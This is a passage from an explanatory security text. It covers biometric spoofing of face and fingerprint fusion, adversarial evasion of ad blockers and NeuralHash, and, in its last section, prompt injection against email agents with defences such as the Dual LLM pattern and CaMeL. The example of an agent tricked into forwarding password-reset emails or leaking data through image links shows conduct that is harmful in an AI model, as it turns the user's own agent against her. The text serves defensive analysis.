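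Putting the fingerprint check first also limits trial and error against the face model, but only partly. A fraudster can open an account in his own name, pass with his own finger and then test altered pictures on the face model, unless the office counts failed face checks on each account. The order also doesn't stop an attacker from preparing a transfer attack, since he does that on a substitute model.

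The office should also avoid revealing which check failed. Suppose one in ten fake fingers and one in ten altered pictures would pass. A fraudster who learns that a fake finger has passed can keep using it while he tries different pictures, and needs about 20 attempts. If he learns only that he was rejected, he needs about 100. The office can collect the fingerprint and the picture together, run the face model only if the fingerprint passes, and send the same reply after the same delay whichever check fails.

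Order matters more if the system can stop early. In serial fusion, a claimant gives a second trait only if the result from the first leaves doubt. Marcialis and Roli proposed this in *Serial fusion of fingerprint and face matchers* (2007) to save honest users time and effort. In *Personal identity verification by serial fusion of fingerprint and face matchers* (2009), Marcialis, Roli and Didaci added a mathematical model that predicts how well two matchers will perform in a given order, so that a designer can trade accuracy against speed. They tested it on benchmark face and fingerprint images.

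If the office skips the second check after an excellent first score, some fraudsters have to pass only one. Suppose a quarter of the successful fake fingers score so well that the office doesn't ask for a face. The fraudster's chance of passing then rises from 12% to $5\% + 15\% \times 60\% = 14\%$. If the face comes first, and half of the successful fake faces score that well, it rises to $30\% + 30\% \times 20\% = 36\%$. An office that wants to save people time should therefore let them skip a check only after an excellent score on the trait that is harder to fake.

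Roli, Fumera and Marcialis (2012), in *Evaluation of serial and parallel multibiometric systems under spoofing attacks*, later tested real spoofing attacks on serial systems and on parallel ones, which always collect both traits. A single fake trait could defeat either kind. The researchers still found that serial systems offered a good compromise between accuracy, speed and resistance to spoofing.

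### One fake is often enough

Kamat and Govindaraju (2010), in *Evaluation of biometric spoofing in a multimodal system*, questioned the long-held assumption that an intruder would have to fake every trait a combined system measures. They argued that such a system has more places to attack and that defeating some of its parts may be enough. Early experiments supported their doubts, including one on a system that used face, fingerprint and iris. But most of these experiments only simulated the fakes. The researchers assumed that the attacker could make a perfect copy, and drew each fake's score from the real person's scores.

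Akhtar (2012), in *Security of Multimodal Biometric Systems against Spoof Attacks*, replaced the assumption with real presentation attacks. The fake fingerprints came in four materials. The silicone set covered 142 fingers, with 20 fakes of each, and the latex, gelatin and alginate sets covered 80 fingers each, with three fakes of each. There were also three sets of fake faces:

- photographs of 40 people, taken in much the same setting as the pictures on file and shown to the camera on a laptop screen;
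- personal photographs that 25 people had supplied, like those a fraudster might find on social media;
- printed photographs of 50 people, from a public research collection.

No collection contained both faces and fingerprints from the same people, so Akhtar paired them at random to make artificial users. He used 40% of these users to tune the system and 60% to test it, and averaged the results over 25 runs with different pairings and splits. One program compared the ridge details of the fingerprints, and another compared facial landmarks such as the nose and eyes.

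The table shows the results for latex fingerprints and the laptop photographs. Akhtar set every threshold so that the system would accept 1% of ordinary impostors, who present their own face and finger.

| Way of combining the scores | Honest users rejected | Fake face accepted | Fake fingerprint accepted | Both fake, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 17.41% | 15.58% | 28.38% | 46.00% |
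| Product | 5.15% | 1.93% | 63.22% | 66.57% |
| Weighted sum | 5.05% | 2.17% | 64.91% | 67.83% |
| Likelihood ratio | 5.46% | 1.22% | 64.94% | 66.38% |

With the weighted sum, an attacker using a latex fingerprint and his own face got in 65% of the time. Adding a fake face raised that by only three percentage points. A stricter threshold helped only a little. When Akhtar cut the acceptance of ordinary impostors to 0.1%, the system still accepted 56% of the fake fingerprints, and it rejected 8% of honest users instead of 5%. The plain sum accepted fewer fake fingerprints but rejected one honest user in six.

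Weaker fakes, in this case silicone fingerprints and personal photographs, succeeded much less often. The weighted sum accepted 19.4% of attacks that used only a fake fingerprint and about 1% of those that used only a fake face, a success rate no higher than an ordinary impostor's.

Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2012) also conclude, in *Security evaluation of biometric authentication systems under real spoofing attacks*, that one fake trait can defeat a combined system. They come from the same laboratory as Akhtar, so this is not an independent replication. A simulation study, *Possibility of spoof attack against robustness of multibiometric authentication systems* (2011), is a little more favourable to combined systems, finding them generally but not always more robust than single-trait systems. Akhtar likewise found that an attacker who had faked both traits did worse against a combined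 system than against either matcher alone.

The experiment paired each artificial user's fake face and fake finger at random, so it couldn't show whether attackers who are good at faking one tend to be good at faking the other. The refund office's fraudster succeeds 12% or 20% of the time depending on whether they do.

### Why the face counted for so little

The table shows low acceptance rates for fake faces, even though the laptop photographs scored almost as well on the face matcher as the real people did. The photographs failed because the face score had little effect on the total score.

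The weighted sum is $w_0 + w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2$, where $s_1$ is the face score and $s_2$ the fingerprint score. Akhtar chose the weights that best separated honest users from ordinary impostors, which means making

$$\frac{(\mu_I - \mu_G)^2}{\sigma_I^2 + \sigma_G^2}$$

as large as possible. Here $\mu_G$ and $\mu_I$ are the average totals for honest users and impostors, and $\sigma_G^2$ and $\sigma_I^2$ are the variances. The face matcher often gave strangers and honest users similar scores, while the fingerprint matcher separated them well, so this method favours the fingerprint. There were no fakes in the data that set the weights, which therefore measure how well each trait distinguishes one person from another and not how hard it is to fake.

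Suppose the fingerprint score has a weight of 0.8, the face score has a weight of 0.2, and a claimant needs a weighted total of 0.6. A fraudster's fake finger scores 0.8 and his own face scores 0.3, for a total of 0.70, so the system accepts him. Another fraudster's fake face scores 0.9 and his own finger scores 0.05, for a total of 0.22, so the system rejects him. If the system instead required at least 0.5 on each check, it would reject both.

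Multiplying the scores wasn't safer in Akhtar's experiment. A low score on either check should pull the product down, but strangers' faces probably didn't score low enough. In the same example, the fraudster with a fake finger and the wrong face gets a product of 0.24, which would pass a threshold of 0.2. The one with a fake face and the wrong finger gets 0.045.

One response is to design the fusion rule to account for fakes. *Robustness of multimodal biometric fusion methods against spoof attacks* (2009) proposes two rules that factor in how secure each trait is, along with its score and sample quality. One extends the likelihood ratio, which divides the probability of seeing these scores from an honest user by the probability of seeing them from an impostor. This version counts successful fakes among the impostors. The paper reports that both rules resist fakes better than traditional rules.

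Akhtar tested the extended likelihood ratio on the latex fingerprints and found that it accepted 64.68% of them, barely fewer than the 64.94% accepted by the ordinary version. On the silicone set, at the stricter threshold, it rejected 8.3% of honest users instead of 4.6% and accepted nearly as many fake fingerprints. Akhtar blames the assumption that every successful fake is a perfect copy. Under that assumption, the weighted sum should have accepted 95% of the latex fingerprints and 96% of the silicone ones, but it accepted 65% and 19%. Akhtar left out the measure of sample quality used in the original design, so the test wasn't entirely fair to the extended likelihood ratio.

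The rule also requires estimates of how likely an attack is and how secure each matcher is, and Akhtar points out that these can't be learned from ordinary training data. Rodrigues and Govindaraju, in *Assessment of Biometric Robustness Against Spoof Attacks*, acknowledge that people had mostly graded a trait's security as low, medium or high. Setting a separate minimum score for each check requires no such estimates. It would reject more honest people than adding the scores together does, but an office can measure how many more before the system goes live.

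### Four fingers and a face

Checking more fingers might reduce the effect of a single fake. In *Robust multimodal face and fingerprint fusion in the presence of spoofing attacks*, Wild, Radu and colleagues (2016) tested a system that measured one face and four fingers. They built 85 artificial users from public collections of real and fake samples, and replaced zero to five of each user's samples with fakes.

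They measured performance by the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of honest users rejected equals the share of attackers accepted. With a simple sum, the equal error rate rose from 0% without fakes to 2.32% with one fake and 12.24% with five. These results aren't directly comparable with Akhtar's, which look far worse, because Akhtar fixed the threshold before the attack, as a real office must. An equal error rate uses a threshold chosen after seeing how the fakes score, so it shows how well the office could do if it knew about the attack in advance.

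Wild and colleagues found that fake faces were more dangerous than fake fingers. The error rate was 7.33% when the single fake was always the face and 1.19% when it was always a finger. Every sample had the same weight in the sum, so the difference must come from the scores. Fake faces were probably closer to the originals than fake fingers were, although Wild and colleagues note that the poor quality of some face videos affected the result. An office therefore can't assume that a fake fingerprint will be the more dangerous one just because it was in Akhtar's system.

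Replacing the sum with the median helped against fakes. Suppose a fraudster has one fake that scores 0.95 and four genuine samples of his own that score 0.1 each. The average is 0.27, but the median is still 0.1. In the experiment, the median's equal error rate was 0.87% with one fake and 1.20% with two. Without any fakes, its error rate was 0.42%, while the sum made no errors. The median of two numbers is their average, so this method needs at least three samples and doesn't help an office that takes only one face image and one fingerprint.

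### How hard is it to fake a fingerprint?

Getting hold of a fingerprint is probably harder than copying it. By contrast, a camera can record a face from a distance without the person noticing, and many people publish photographs of themselves. Akhtar's fake fingerprints all came from people who had cooperated in making them. A fraudster working from a mark on a glass would usually have a poorer print to copy, so Akhtar's figures probably overstate the threat from strangers. They may be about right for relatives, carers and others who can get a claimant to cooperate.

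The material of the copy also matters. The latex copies looked very much like the original prints, while the silicone copies had visible flaws. Even the good copies scored lower than real fingers, because a copy seldom reproduces every ridge detail. Photographs of faces have no comparable disadvantage if they resemble the picture on file. This supports Raff and colleagues' view that fingerprints are harder to fake than faces, but a 65% acceptance rate in a system that relied heavily on fingerprints is a reason not to rely on them alone.

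Phone fingerprint sensors are often too small to read a whole fingertip, so the phone stores several partial images and accepts a match with any of them. If a stranger's finger has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching any one partial image and the phone stores 24, one touch has about a 0.24% chance of success, and five touches with different fingers have about a 1.2% chance. An attacker can improve these odds by finding a partial pattern that many people share, sometimes called a master print.

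The refund office also needs to know whose fingerprint the phone is checking. A phone normally compares a finger with those its owner has enrolled and tells the app whether they match, so a fraudster can get a genuine match by enrolling his own finger on his own phone. To verify the claimant by fingerprint, the office must either hold her print and compare it itself, or link her phone to her account at a time when it knows who she is. Raff and colleagues consider in-person registration with a cryptographic key an even better remedy than a fingerprint. The office can also cancel and replace a stolen key, which it can't do with a fingerprint.

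Some attacks bypass the sensor, so the difficulty of moulding a fake finger does not protect against them. Gomez-Barrero, Galbally and colleagues used such an attack on a combined face and iris system and found the system highly vulnerable whichever fusion rule it used.

### Detecting the fake itself

Presentation-attack detection is separate from matching and checks whether the finger or face is live. For fingerprints, a sensor can check for signs of life such as a pulse or sweat, or software can check the image for flaws left by fake materials. For faces, software can check for the texture of a print or screen, or for the way a flat picture moves.

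Wild and colleagues built a fingerprint detector from 300 small classifiers that vote on each image. It was right 84% of the time on a difficult set of fakes, where the best previous entry in a public competition had scored 68.8%. For faces, they used an existing open-source detector, which reached about 85%. They tested both detectors on fixed collections of fakes, with no attacker adjusting the fakes to get past them. They warn that new materials remain a problem for detectors like these.

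In one comparison, the fingerprint liveness detector misjudged 18.36% of live fingers and the same share of fakes. A detector with these error rates can add protection, but it also turns away many honest users. If it had screened Akhtar's latex fingerprints, and its errors had been independent of the matcher's, the weighted sum would have accepted about 12% of the fakes instead of 65%. It would also have rejected about 22% of honest users instead of 5%. The share of fakes accepted could be higher than 12%, because a copy good enough to match well may also look live to the detector.

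False alarms become more likely when a system collects several samples. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of live samples has a 23% chance of flagging at least one of five. When Wild and colleagues rejected anyone with even one suspicious sample, the equal error rate rose to about 22%.

Combining the detector's score with the matching score for each sample before deciding gave much better results. The method discards samples far from the median on these two scores and averages the rest. Its equal error rate was 0.47% without fakes and stayed between 0.81% and 1.81% however many of the five samples were fake. Using matching scores also cut the fingerprint detector's error rate from 18.36% to 13.86%, since fakes tend to match slightly less well than live fingers.

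The way a system treats a suspicious sample can also undo the second check. Wild and colleagues describe an earlier design that ignores the matching score of any sample that looks fake. If the refund office did this with one face and one finger, a fraudster could present an obviously fake finger, and the office would decide on the face alone. A system with only two checks should treat a suspected fake as a failed check or refer the claimant to a member of staff.

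### A second check without a second body part

A phone can also test whether a face video is live by comparing it with other sensors. The claimant doesn't have to give a fingerprint, and the office doesn't have to store one. Chen, Pande and Mohapatra (2014), in *Sensor-Assisted Facial Recognition*, built such a system on an ordinary smartphone. The user holds the phone in front of her face and moves it a short way sideways while it records a video. The phone then runs two tests:

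1. To detect photographs and replayed videos, it uses the motion sensor to find the moments when the phone was furthest left and furthest right. It takes video frames from those moments and fits two lines to the edge of the nose. On a real face, the angle between the lines points the other way once the camera has passed the middle of the face. On a flat picture it doesn't change direction.
2. To detect camera injection, a server extracts the small, unintended shakes from the video and compares them with the shakes that the motion sensor recorded. A live video should shake when the phone does. If the correlation is below 0.4, the system assumes that the video is a recording.

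Nine volunteers made 180 genuine attempts, and the researchers mounted 270 attacks with printed photographs and replayed videos. The nose test caught 97% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 3% of the genuine attempts. The shake test caught 95% of injected recordings and wrongly flagged 2% of genuine attempts. A login took about two seconds, roughly a ninth as long as a commercial program took when it asked users to turn their heads in several directions.

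These figures are probably somewhat optimistic. Chen and colleagues chose the edge-finding method for the nose test because it gave the best results on the same trials they report. They set the 0.4 threshold on one half of the injection data, but used the other half both to choose a filter setting and to measure accuracy. That half contained only 45 attacks, so a few more misses would have changed the result noticeably. Eight of the nine volunteers were men, and all were under 40.

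If the refund office used both tests alongside its face match, and their errors were independent, it would reject about 6.8% of honest claimants. That is more than the 4.94% it would reject with the fingerprint check, but these claimants could try again two seconds later, and the office wouldn't need a helpdesk for people whose fingerprints can't be read.

The shake test works only if the attacker can't forge the motion readings. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this assumption, and argue that forgery would require software that alters the video and the readings so that they match, and that no such tool existed in 2014. The assumption is reasonable for an attacker who has borrowed a victim's phone for a few minutes. But the office's fraudster owns his phone and has time to modify it, and both the video and the readings come from that phone. The office would need proof from the phone's hardware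 that neither has been altered, or a camera of its own.

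## Laboratory experiments on where in a pipeline the classifier sits

An ad blocker has to rely on a page supplied by the website that wants to show the advertisement. Ad blockers are useful for studying placement because developers have put classifiers for the same task at three different points in the browser. Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) attacked all three designs in *AdVersarial*.

Most ad blockers rely on public lists of the web addresses and page code that ads use, and websites respond by changing their code. A perceptual ad blocker looks for things a person would see, such as the word "Sponsored" or the AdChoices logo that many advertising networks put on their ads. Regulators require ads to be recognisable, so a website can't simply remove these labels.

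### Three places to look for an advertisement

The earliest place for an ad blocker's classifier is the page's code, before the browser draws anything. An ad blocker called Ad-Highlighter compares each image listed in the code with the AdChoices logo and hides the frame around any match. But the website's owner writes that code, and it needn't resemble what appears on the screen. A page can assemble the logo from fragments or cut it out of a larger file. CNN's website stored its logos in a larger file to save on downloads, which was enough to fool Ad-Highlighter. Facebook scrambled the code behind the word "Sponsored" and planted hidden copies of the label in ordinary posts, so that ad blockers would hide those posts too.

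A frame-based ad blocker waits until the browser has drawn each frame and then classifies the picture. Percival, a modification of the Chromium browser, works roughly this way. Tricks with page code, such as splitting a logo into fragments, no longer help advertisers evade the classifier, because the browser has already combined the fragments into a single image. The advertising network can still alter the ad's pixels.

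A page-based ad blocker takes a screenshot of the whole page and runs a detector that draws boxes around the ads. Adblock Plus, a popular blocker, took this approach in its Sentinel project. The ad network can alter the ad, and the publisher can alter everything around it.

Tramèr and colleagues collected test material from ten popular news websites and attacked seven classifiers. The Sentinel detector had not been released, so they trained a similar one themselves. To keep the test fair, the people who built the team's detectors did not communicate with the people who attacked them.

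| Classifier | What it examines | Missed without an attack | Evasion attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average hash (a simple image fingerprint) | Page elements | 3 of 41 logos | 100% |
| SIFT (matches corners and edges) | Page elements | 0 of 17 logos | 100% |
| Text recognition | Page elements | 1 of 17 logos | 100% |
| Logo detector | Rendered frames | 5 of 29 ads | 100% |
| General ad classifier | Rendered frames | 21 of 39 ads | 100% |
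| Percival's classifier | Rendered frames | 3 of 33 ads | 100% |
| Sentinel-style detector | Screenshot of the page | 6 of 30 ads | 95–100% |

The miss rates aren't comparable across the three designs, because each design needed its own test material. The attack success rates are so uniform that the classifier's placement clearly didn't affect whether an attack would work, though it did affect who could carry one out and what else they could do with it.

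Attacks on rendered frames were the simplest. The ad network changed each pixel of its own ad by at most two or four steps on the 255-step brightness scale. Attacks on the screenshot were harder because no attacker controls the whole picture. The publisher doesn't know which ads will appear, and the ad network doesn't know what will surround them. Tramèr and colleagues dealt with this by optimising a single, nearly transparent pattern over 200 screenshots of news pages at once. Laid over the whole page, it made the detector miss every ad in 20 new screenshots. None of the websites or ads in the new screenshots had appeared in the first 200, so any publisher could have reused the pattern.

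The ad network's version was less general. One pattern worked 95% of the time for all its ads on the BBC's website, but it was hard to make a pattern that worked for every ad on every website, because the detector relied heavily on page layout.

Publishers may also want to detect visitors who use ad blockers so they can refuse to show them the page. Tramèr and colleagues made a harmless-looking footer that the screenshot detector mistook for an ad on 19 of 20 pages. A script on the page can then check whether the footer has disappeared.

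### One user's post can hide another's

The screenshot design also creates a new kind of harm by letting one user hide another user's posts. In a demonstration, a Facebook user named Jerry uploads an altered picture that appears next to a post by Tom. The detector draws its box around Tom's harmless post, and the ad blocker hides the post from everyone who uses the blocker. Facebook would not let Jerry delete Tom's post, but his picture can get it hidden because the ad blocker is allowed to change anything on the page.

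The attack works because the detector uses the whole screenshot to decide where each box goes, a design that makes it faster and more accurate. A classifier that receives one frame at a time can't confuse Jerry's content with Tom's in this way. Tramèr and colleagues give no success rate for the demonstration, so it shows that the harm is possible but not how reliably an attacker could cause it.

To confirm that a "Sponsored" label was genuine, Ad-Highlighter clicked the link and checked whether it led to Facebook's advertising policy. An attacker who could post a link could therefore try to send other users' browsers to an address of the attacker's choice. When Tramèr and colleagues tried this, it failed only because Facebook sends outgoing links through an intermediate page that Ad-Highlighter happened not to follow.

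Both harms depend on what the classifier's output can trigger. If the ad blocker only dimmed suspected ads, Tom's friends could still read the post, but the blocker's users would still see the ads faintly.

### A classifier that anyone can download

An ad blocker that examines rendered pixels no longer has to keep up with changes to page code, but it then depends on an image classifier in what Tramèr and colleagues consider about the worst conditions possible. The program runs on users' own computers, as do the phishing filters in some browsers, so an advertising network can download it and test altered ads until one gets through. The ad blocker also has to classify ads while the page is loading. On an ordinary processor, the screenshot detector processed 1.5 pages per second. At that speed, randomized smoothing, a defense that runs the classifier on many noisy copies of an input, would take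 about eleven minutes per page even with only a thousand runs.

Detecting tampered pictures would not be enough to secure an ad blocker. If the blocker hides everything suspicious, an attacker can get innocent posts hidden, and if it shows everything suspicious, advertisers will make their ads look suspicious to get them through.

Tramèr and colleagues reply to Gilmer and colleagues that advertisers are real attackers who have to keep their changes invisible. An advertising network has to show the ad a customer has paid for without visitors noticing anything odd about it. A robust model would therefore be useful here, if one existed that was good and fast enough.

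Ad blockers could keep their filter lists and add an image classifier. Tramèr and colleagues warn that this combination inherits the weaknesses of both, but which weaknesses matter depends on the rule for combining them. If the ad blocker hides whatever either method flags, an advertiser has to evade both, while an attacker who wants legitimate content hidden has to fool only one. Hiding only what both methods flag reverses these requirements.

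The classifier could also run ahead of time, only to suggest new entries for the filter lists. A mistake would then waste some of a list maintainer's time but wouldn't hide anyone's post, and the classifier wouldn't have to be fast. Tramèr and colleagues point out that advertisers would still have a reason to attack it, since every ad it missed would stay off the list for longer.

Running the classifier on a server would keep advertisers from getting the model, but it would require sending the server a screenshot of every page a user visits, including private messages and bank statements.

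### Shrinking and compressing the picture first

Servers usually crop, shrink or compress a picture before giving it to a model. In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2023) measured how much protection these steps provide. Their black-box attacker sees only the label that the system returns, and gradually reduces the alteration to a picture while keeping the label wrong.

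The table shows the average size, measured by sum of squares, of the change that their strongest attack needed to cause any error in an ImageNet classifier. A larger number means a weaker attack.

| Step in front of the model | Attacker ignores the step | Attacker knows the step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | n/a |
| Crop from 256 to 224 pixels across | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Shrink from 1,024 to 224 pixels, keeping selected pixels | 16.5 | 3.7 |
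| Shrink from 1,024 to 224 pixels, blending neighbours | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Reduce to 16 brightness levels | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Compression by a neural network | 25.1 | 15.8 |

Shrinking images with blending made the uninformed attack about seven times weaker. Most of its queries gave the attacker no information, because many slightly different images become identical when shrunk.

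Geometry explains some of these figures. If an attacker spreads the alteration evenly and the system keeps only a share $s$ of the pixels, the alteration has to be $1/\sqrt{s}$ times as large. Cropping an image from 256 to 224 pixels per side gives a factor of $256/224 \approx 1.14$, close to the measured 1.17. Reducing an image from 1,024 to 224 pixels per side by keeping only selected pixels gives $1024/224 \approx 4.6$, which matches the measured factor.

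An attacker who knows the preprocessing step can avoid nearly all of this waste. With cropping and the simplest kind of shrinking, the informed attack did about as well as an attack on the model alone. With JPEG compression, it needed an alteration less than half the size needed against the model alone, so compression can make a model easier to fool.

Compression by a neural network, or several ordinary steps in a row, still left the informed attack more than four times weaker than an attack on the bare model. Attacks aimed at one particular wrong label required an average alteration of 19.1 on the bare model. With shrinking, cropping and JPEG compression together, the average was 283.1 for an uninformed attacker and 153.7 for an informed one. A better attack designed for such combinations might remove some of this protection.

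Attackers can usually identify the preprocessing steps by guessing and checking. On publicly hosted models, Sitawarin and colleagues needed about 50 queries to identify a common resizing step, 52 for an arbitrary crop, 70 for a JPEG setting and 632 for an arbitrary resizing step. The attack kept improving for about 10,000 queries, so identifying the step adds between 0.5% and 6% to the number of queries for the first altered picture and none for later ones.

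These results don't give the refund office much reason to rely on preprocessing. A large alteration is a problem for the attacker only if somebody might see it, and nobody looks at the pictures that claimants submit from home. The limit of five tries per account protects the office much more, because a fraudster would need 2,000 accounts to make 10,000 queries. Identifying a common resizing step would take only ten more accounts.

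Debenedetti and colleagues (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, similarly argue that counting queries understates how difficult these attacks are. The system recognises many of the queries as bad, and a security system can slow down or suspend an account that keeps sending them.

Preprocessing can also add to the attack surface. An attacker can construct a large image that shows something different once the system shrinks it, so even a perfect model would misclassify the original. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2022) found in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* that most defences against this attack fail when the attacker targets the shrinking step and the model together.

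### Apple's split between phone and server

In August 2021 Apple announced a system that divided the work between the user's phone and its own servers. It was meant to find known images of child sexual abuse among photographs that people upload to iCloud, Apple's online storage, without revealing anything about their other photographs. Apple (2021) set out the design in *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features*:

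1. The phone calculates a fingerprint of each photograph with a neural network called NeuralHash and compares it with an encrypted list of fingerprints of known abuse images. It uploads the encrypted result with the photograph. The phone can't read the result, so its owner can't use it to learn what is on the list.
2. Apple's servers can decrypt the matches only if an account has more than a set number of them, initially 30. This threshold protects people against accidental matches.
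3. The servers check low-resolution copies of the matching photographs with a second, independent fingerprint. This check is for harmless pictures that somebody has altered to match the list.
4. An Apple employee looks at the copies. If they show abuse, the employee disables the account and reports it to a child-safety organisation. Human review is there to catch every remaining error, including wrong entries in the list.

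Apple also planned to use only fingerprints supplied independently by at least two child-safety organisations under different governments, so no single government could add, say, fingerprints of protest photographs.

The threshold is very effective against accidents. Apple compared 100 million ordinary photographs with the list and found three false matches, but to be safe it assumed a rate of one in a million. If false matches are independent and an account should have $\lambda$ of them on average, the chance of 30 or more is roughly

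$$\frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^{30}}{30!}$$

For a library of a million photographs, $\lambda$ is 1 and the chance is about $10^{-33}$. Apple's target was one in a trillion ($10^{-12}$), even for a library larger than any that existed. But the calculation doesn't account for deliberate attacks. Someone who can forge one match can forge 31 and send them to the same person, which is why the second fingerprint and the reviewer matter.

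### Attacks on NeuralHash

NeuralHash was already in Apple's operating systems, and people soon extracted it. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) reports that, within 48 hours of the code's publication, anonymous users had made several pictures whose fingerprints matched those of unrelated images.

Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, systematically tested whether pictures could be altered to match listed fingerprints, using a copy of NeuralHash taken from a Mac. They replaced the secret list with the fingerprints of 20,580 dog photographs. They altered 10,000 other pictures, each towards the closest dog fingerprint, and produced an exact match for about 91% of them. Most of the alterations were hard to notice.

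A real attacker wouldn't have the list, but anyone who has a known abuse image can calculate its fingerprint, as the blog Educated Guesswork points out. That attacker would probably have fewer fingerprints to choose from than Struppek and colleagues did, and so might succeed less often.

The experiment covered only the first stage of Apple's design. A forged picture would still have to match on the second fingerprint, which an attacker couldn't download, and then look like child abuse to a reviewer. Struppek and colleagues agree that a second, secret fingerprint on the server would make forgery less effective, but object that the server then has to be able to read the pictures. Apple's design limited that access to low-resolution copies of matching photographs in accounts over the threshold.

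None of these later stages helps against evasion, because they only examine pictures that the phone has already matched. Struppek and colleagues changed the fingerprint of each of 10,000 pictures with barely visible alterations, using about five calculation steps on average. Apple required all 96 bits of the fingerprint to agree, so changing a single bit was enough to prevent a match. Even moderate compression, which many messaging apps apply automatically, changed about two bits on average, so the system might have missed some copies that nobody had tried to disguise.

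Keeping NeuralHash on the server would have denied attackers a copy of the model. Abelson and colleagues accept that server-side systems can be attacked too, but consider this harder when attackers can't test the model freely on their own machines. Struppek and colleagues add that hiding the model wouldn't prevent evasion by ordinary image editing, which requires no knowledge of the model.

The fingerprints also revealed some information about the pictures. A simple classifier given only a picture's fingerprint correctly identified which of 1,000 kinds of object the picture showed in 4.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. That reveals little about any one photograph, but somebody with the fingerprints of thousands of one person's photographs could learn something about the collection.

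### The privacy objection and the end of the plan

Apple put the first stage on the phone to protect privacy, but privacy groups objected to that placement. The digital-rights group EFF called the software a backdoor that would encourage governments to demand more surveillance and censorship. Abelson and colleagues also expected strong pressure to search for other kinds of content once the software was on everyone's phone. Apple replied that it would refuse such demands, and that adding other images to the list would achieve nothing unless someone also coerced its reviewers.

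That reply addresses secret changes to the list better than open legal pressure. A government that can pass a law doesn't need to hide changes from the reviewers, and no arrangement of fingerprints and thresholds can guarantee that a company will keep its promise.

Apple paused its plan to scan photos for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, the company said children can be protected "without companies combing through personal data". Apple gave fuller reasons in a letter to a child-safety group in August 2023. According to TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023), Apple concluded that it couldn't implement the system without endangering users' security and privacy, and mentioned new routes for attackers and the risk of mass surveillance.

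Abandoning the plan also had a drawback. Heat Initiative (2026), the group that received the letter, says that Google, Meta, Amazon and TikTok each made more than a million reports of child sexual abuse in 2025, while Apple made fewer than 300. The gap is too large to ignore, although it doesn't measure how much NeuralHash would have found, because the companies run different kinds of service.

Apple kept a different classifier on the phone. Its Communication Safety feature warns children before they view or send a picture that appears to contain nudity. Under the 2021 design, the phone could send out only a notice to the parents, and only if the child was under 13 and continued after two warnings. An attacker could cause a false alarm by forging a match, but the parents could check it by looking at the picture. Evading the classifier would still let an attacker send a child a nude picture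 without any warning.

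## Laboratory experiments on agents that plan before they read untrusted text

An advertiser has to calculate which pixels to change, but an attacker can often manipulate a language model just by writing a sentence. A language model is a program that reads text and continues it. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a function that sends email. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a set format. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next.

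Suppose a clerk at the refund office has an agent that can read and send her email, and she asks it to summarise her latest messages. A fraudster who knows only her email address can send her a message that tells the agent to forward him every email containing a password-reset link. The model receives the clerk's request and the fraudster's message as a single stream of text, and it may act on either. Placing instructions in text that a language model reads, so that the model acts for the attacker, is called prompt injection. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, compares the agent to a confused deputy, the security term for a program that an attacker tricks into misusing its own authority.

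An agent that can't send email could still leak the clerk's private data. Willison points out that it could show her an image whose web address contains the data. Her computer would then send the data out just by loading the image.

An ordinary agent chooses each step after reading the results of the last one, so the fraudster's text can influence every later decision. In several designs, a model makes these decisions earlier, planning from the clerk's request alone, and software then carries out the plan. If the clerk asks for a summary, the plan is to fetch the messages, summarise them and show the result. The plan has no step that sends anything, and text that arrives later can't add one, even if the model that reads the messages follows every instruction in them.

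### One model plans and another reads

Willison's proposal uses two language models and a controller, which is ordinary software. The privileged model can use tools but never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. A summary of the latest email works like this:

1. The privileged model reads the clerk's request and asks for the latest email.
2. The controller fetches the email, stores it under a name such as VAR1, and gives the privileged model only the name.
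3. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller passes the email to the quarantined model and stores the answer as VAR2.
4. The privileged model tells the controller to show VAR2 to the clerk.

The quarantined model's answer may reach the privileged model only if the controller can check it completely, for example when the answer must be one of five fixed categories.

Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. An attacker can also still write the summary that the user reads. The summary might persuade the user to copy scrambled text into a website, and that text could contain the user's own private data. Willison proposed the pattern but didn't test it.

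### The same plan with a different address

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) addresses a weakness that Willison had missed. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the weakness with a task much like this one: a clerk asks her agent to find Bob's address in her last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. The planner, a privileged model, turns the request into a short program in a restricted version of the Python language. The program fetches the last email, has a quarantined model extract Bob's address, and sends the reminder to that address.
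2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the email and labels it as coming from an untrusted source.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and must return something in the form of an email address. The interpreter records that this address came from the email, so the address is untrusted too.
4. Before sending, the interpreter checks the policy for the email tool, which says that the recipient must be trusted. If the address is one that the clerk's policy already accepts, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the interpreter asks her to approve it.

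If hidden text in the email makes the quarantined model return the fraudster's address instead of Bob's, the plan still has the same steps in the same order, and the answer is still a valid email address. Under the two-model pattern, the agent sends the message to the fraudster. A lost reminder does little harm, but the same trick works when the clerk asks the agent to send Bob a confidential document. Under CaMeL, the interpreter stops before sending the message because the fraudster's address isn't trusted.

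The policy is a second check that uses different evidence. The quarantined model works from the email's text, while the interpreter checks where the data came from, which the fraudster can't change by rewording the message. The check covers only what the policy specifies, though. If the clerk asks for a summary to be sent to her manager, the recipient is trusted, but the fraudster can still influence the summary.

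Python was a convenient choice for CaMeL's plans because language models write it well. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues, however, that some Python features, such as errors that change which line runs next, make it hard to prove in advance where data will go. *CaMeLoT* (2026) extends CaMeL with temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events, to verify plans before they run.

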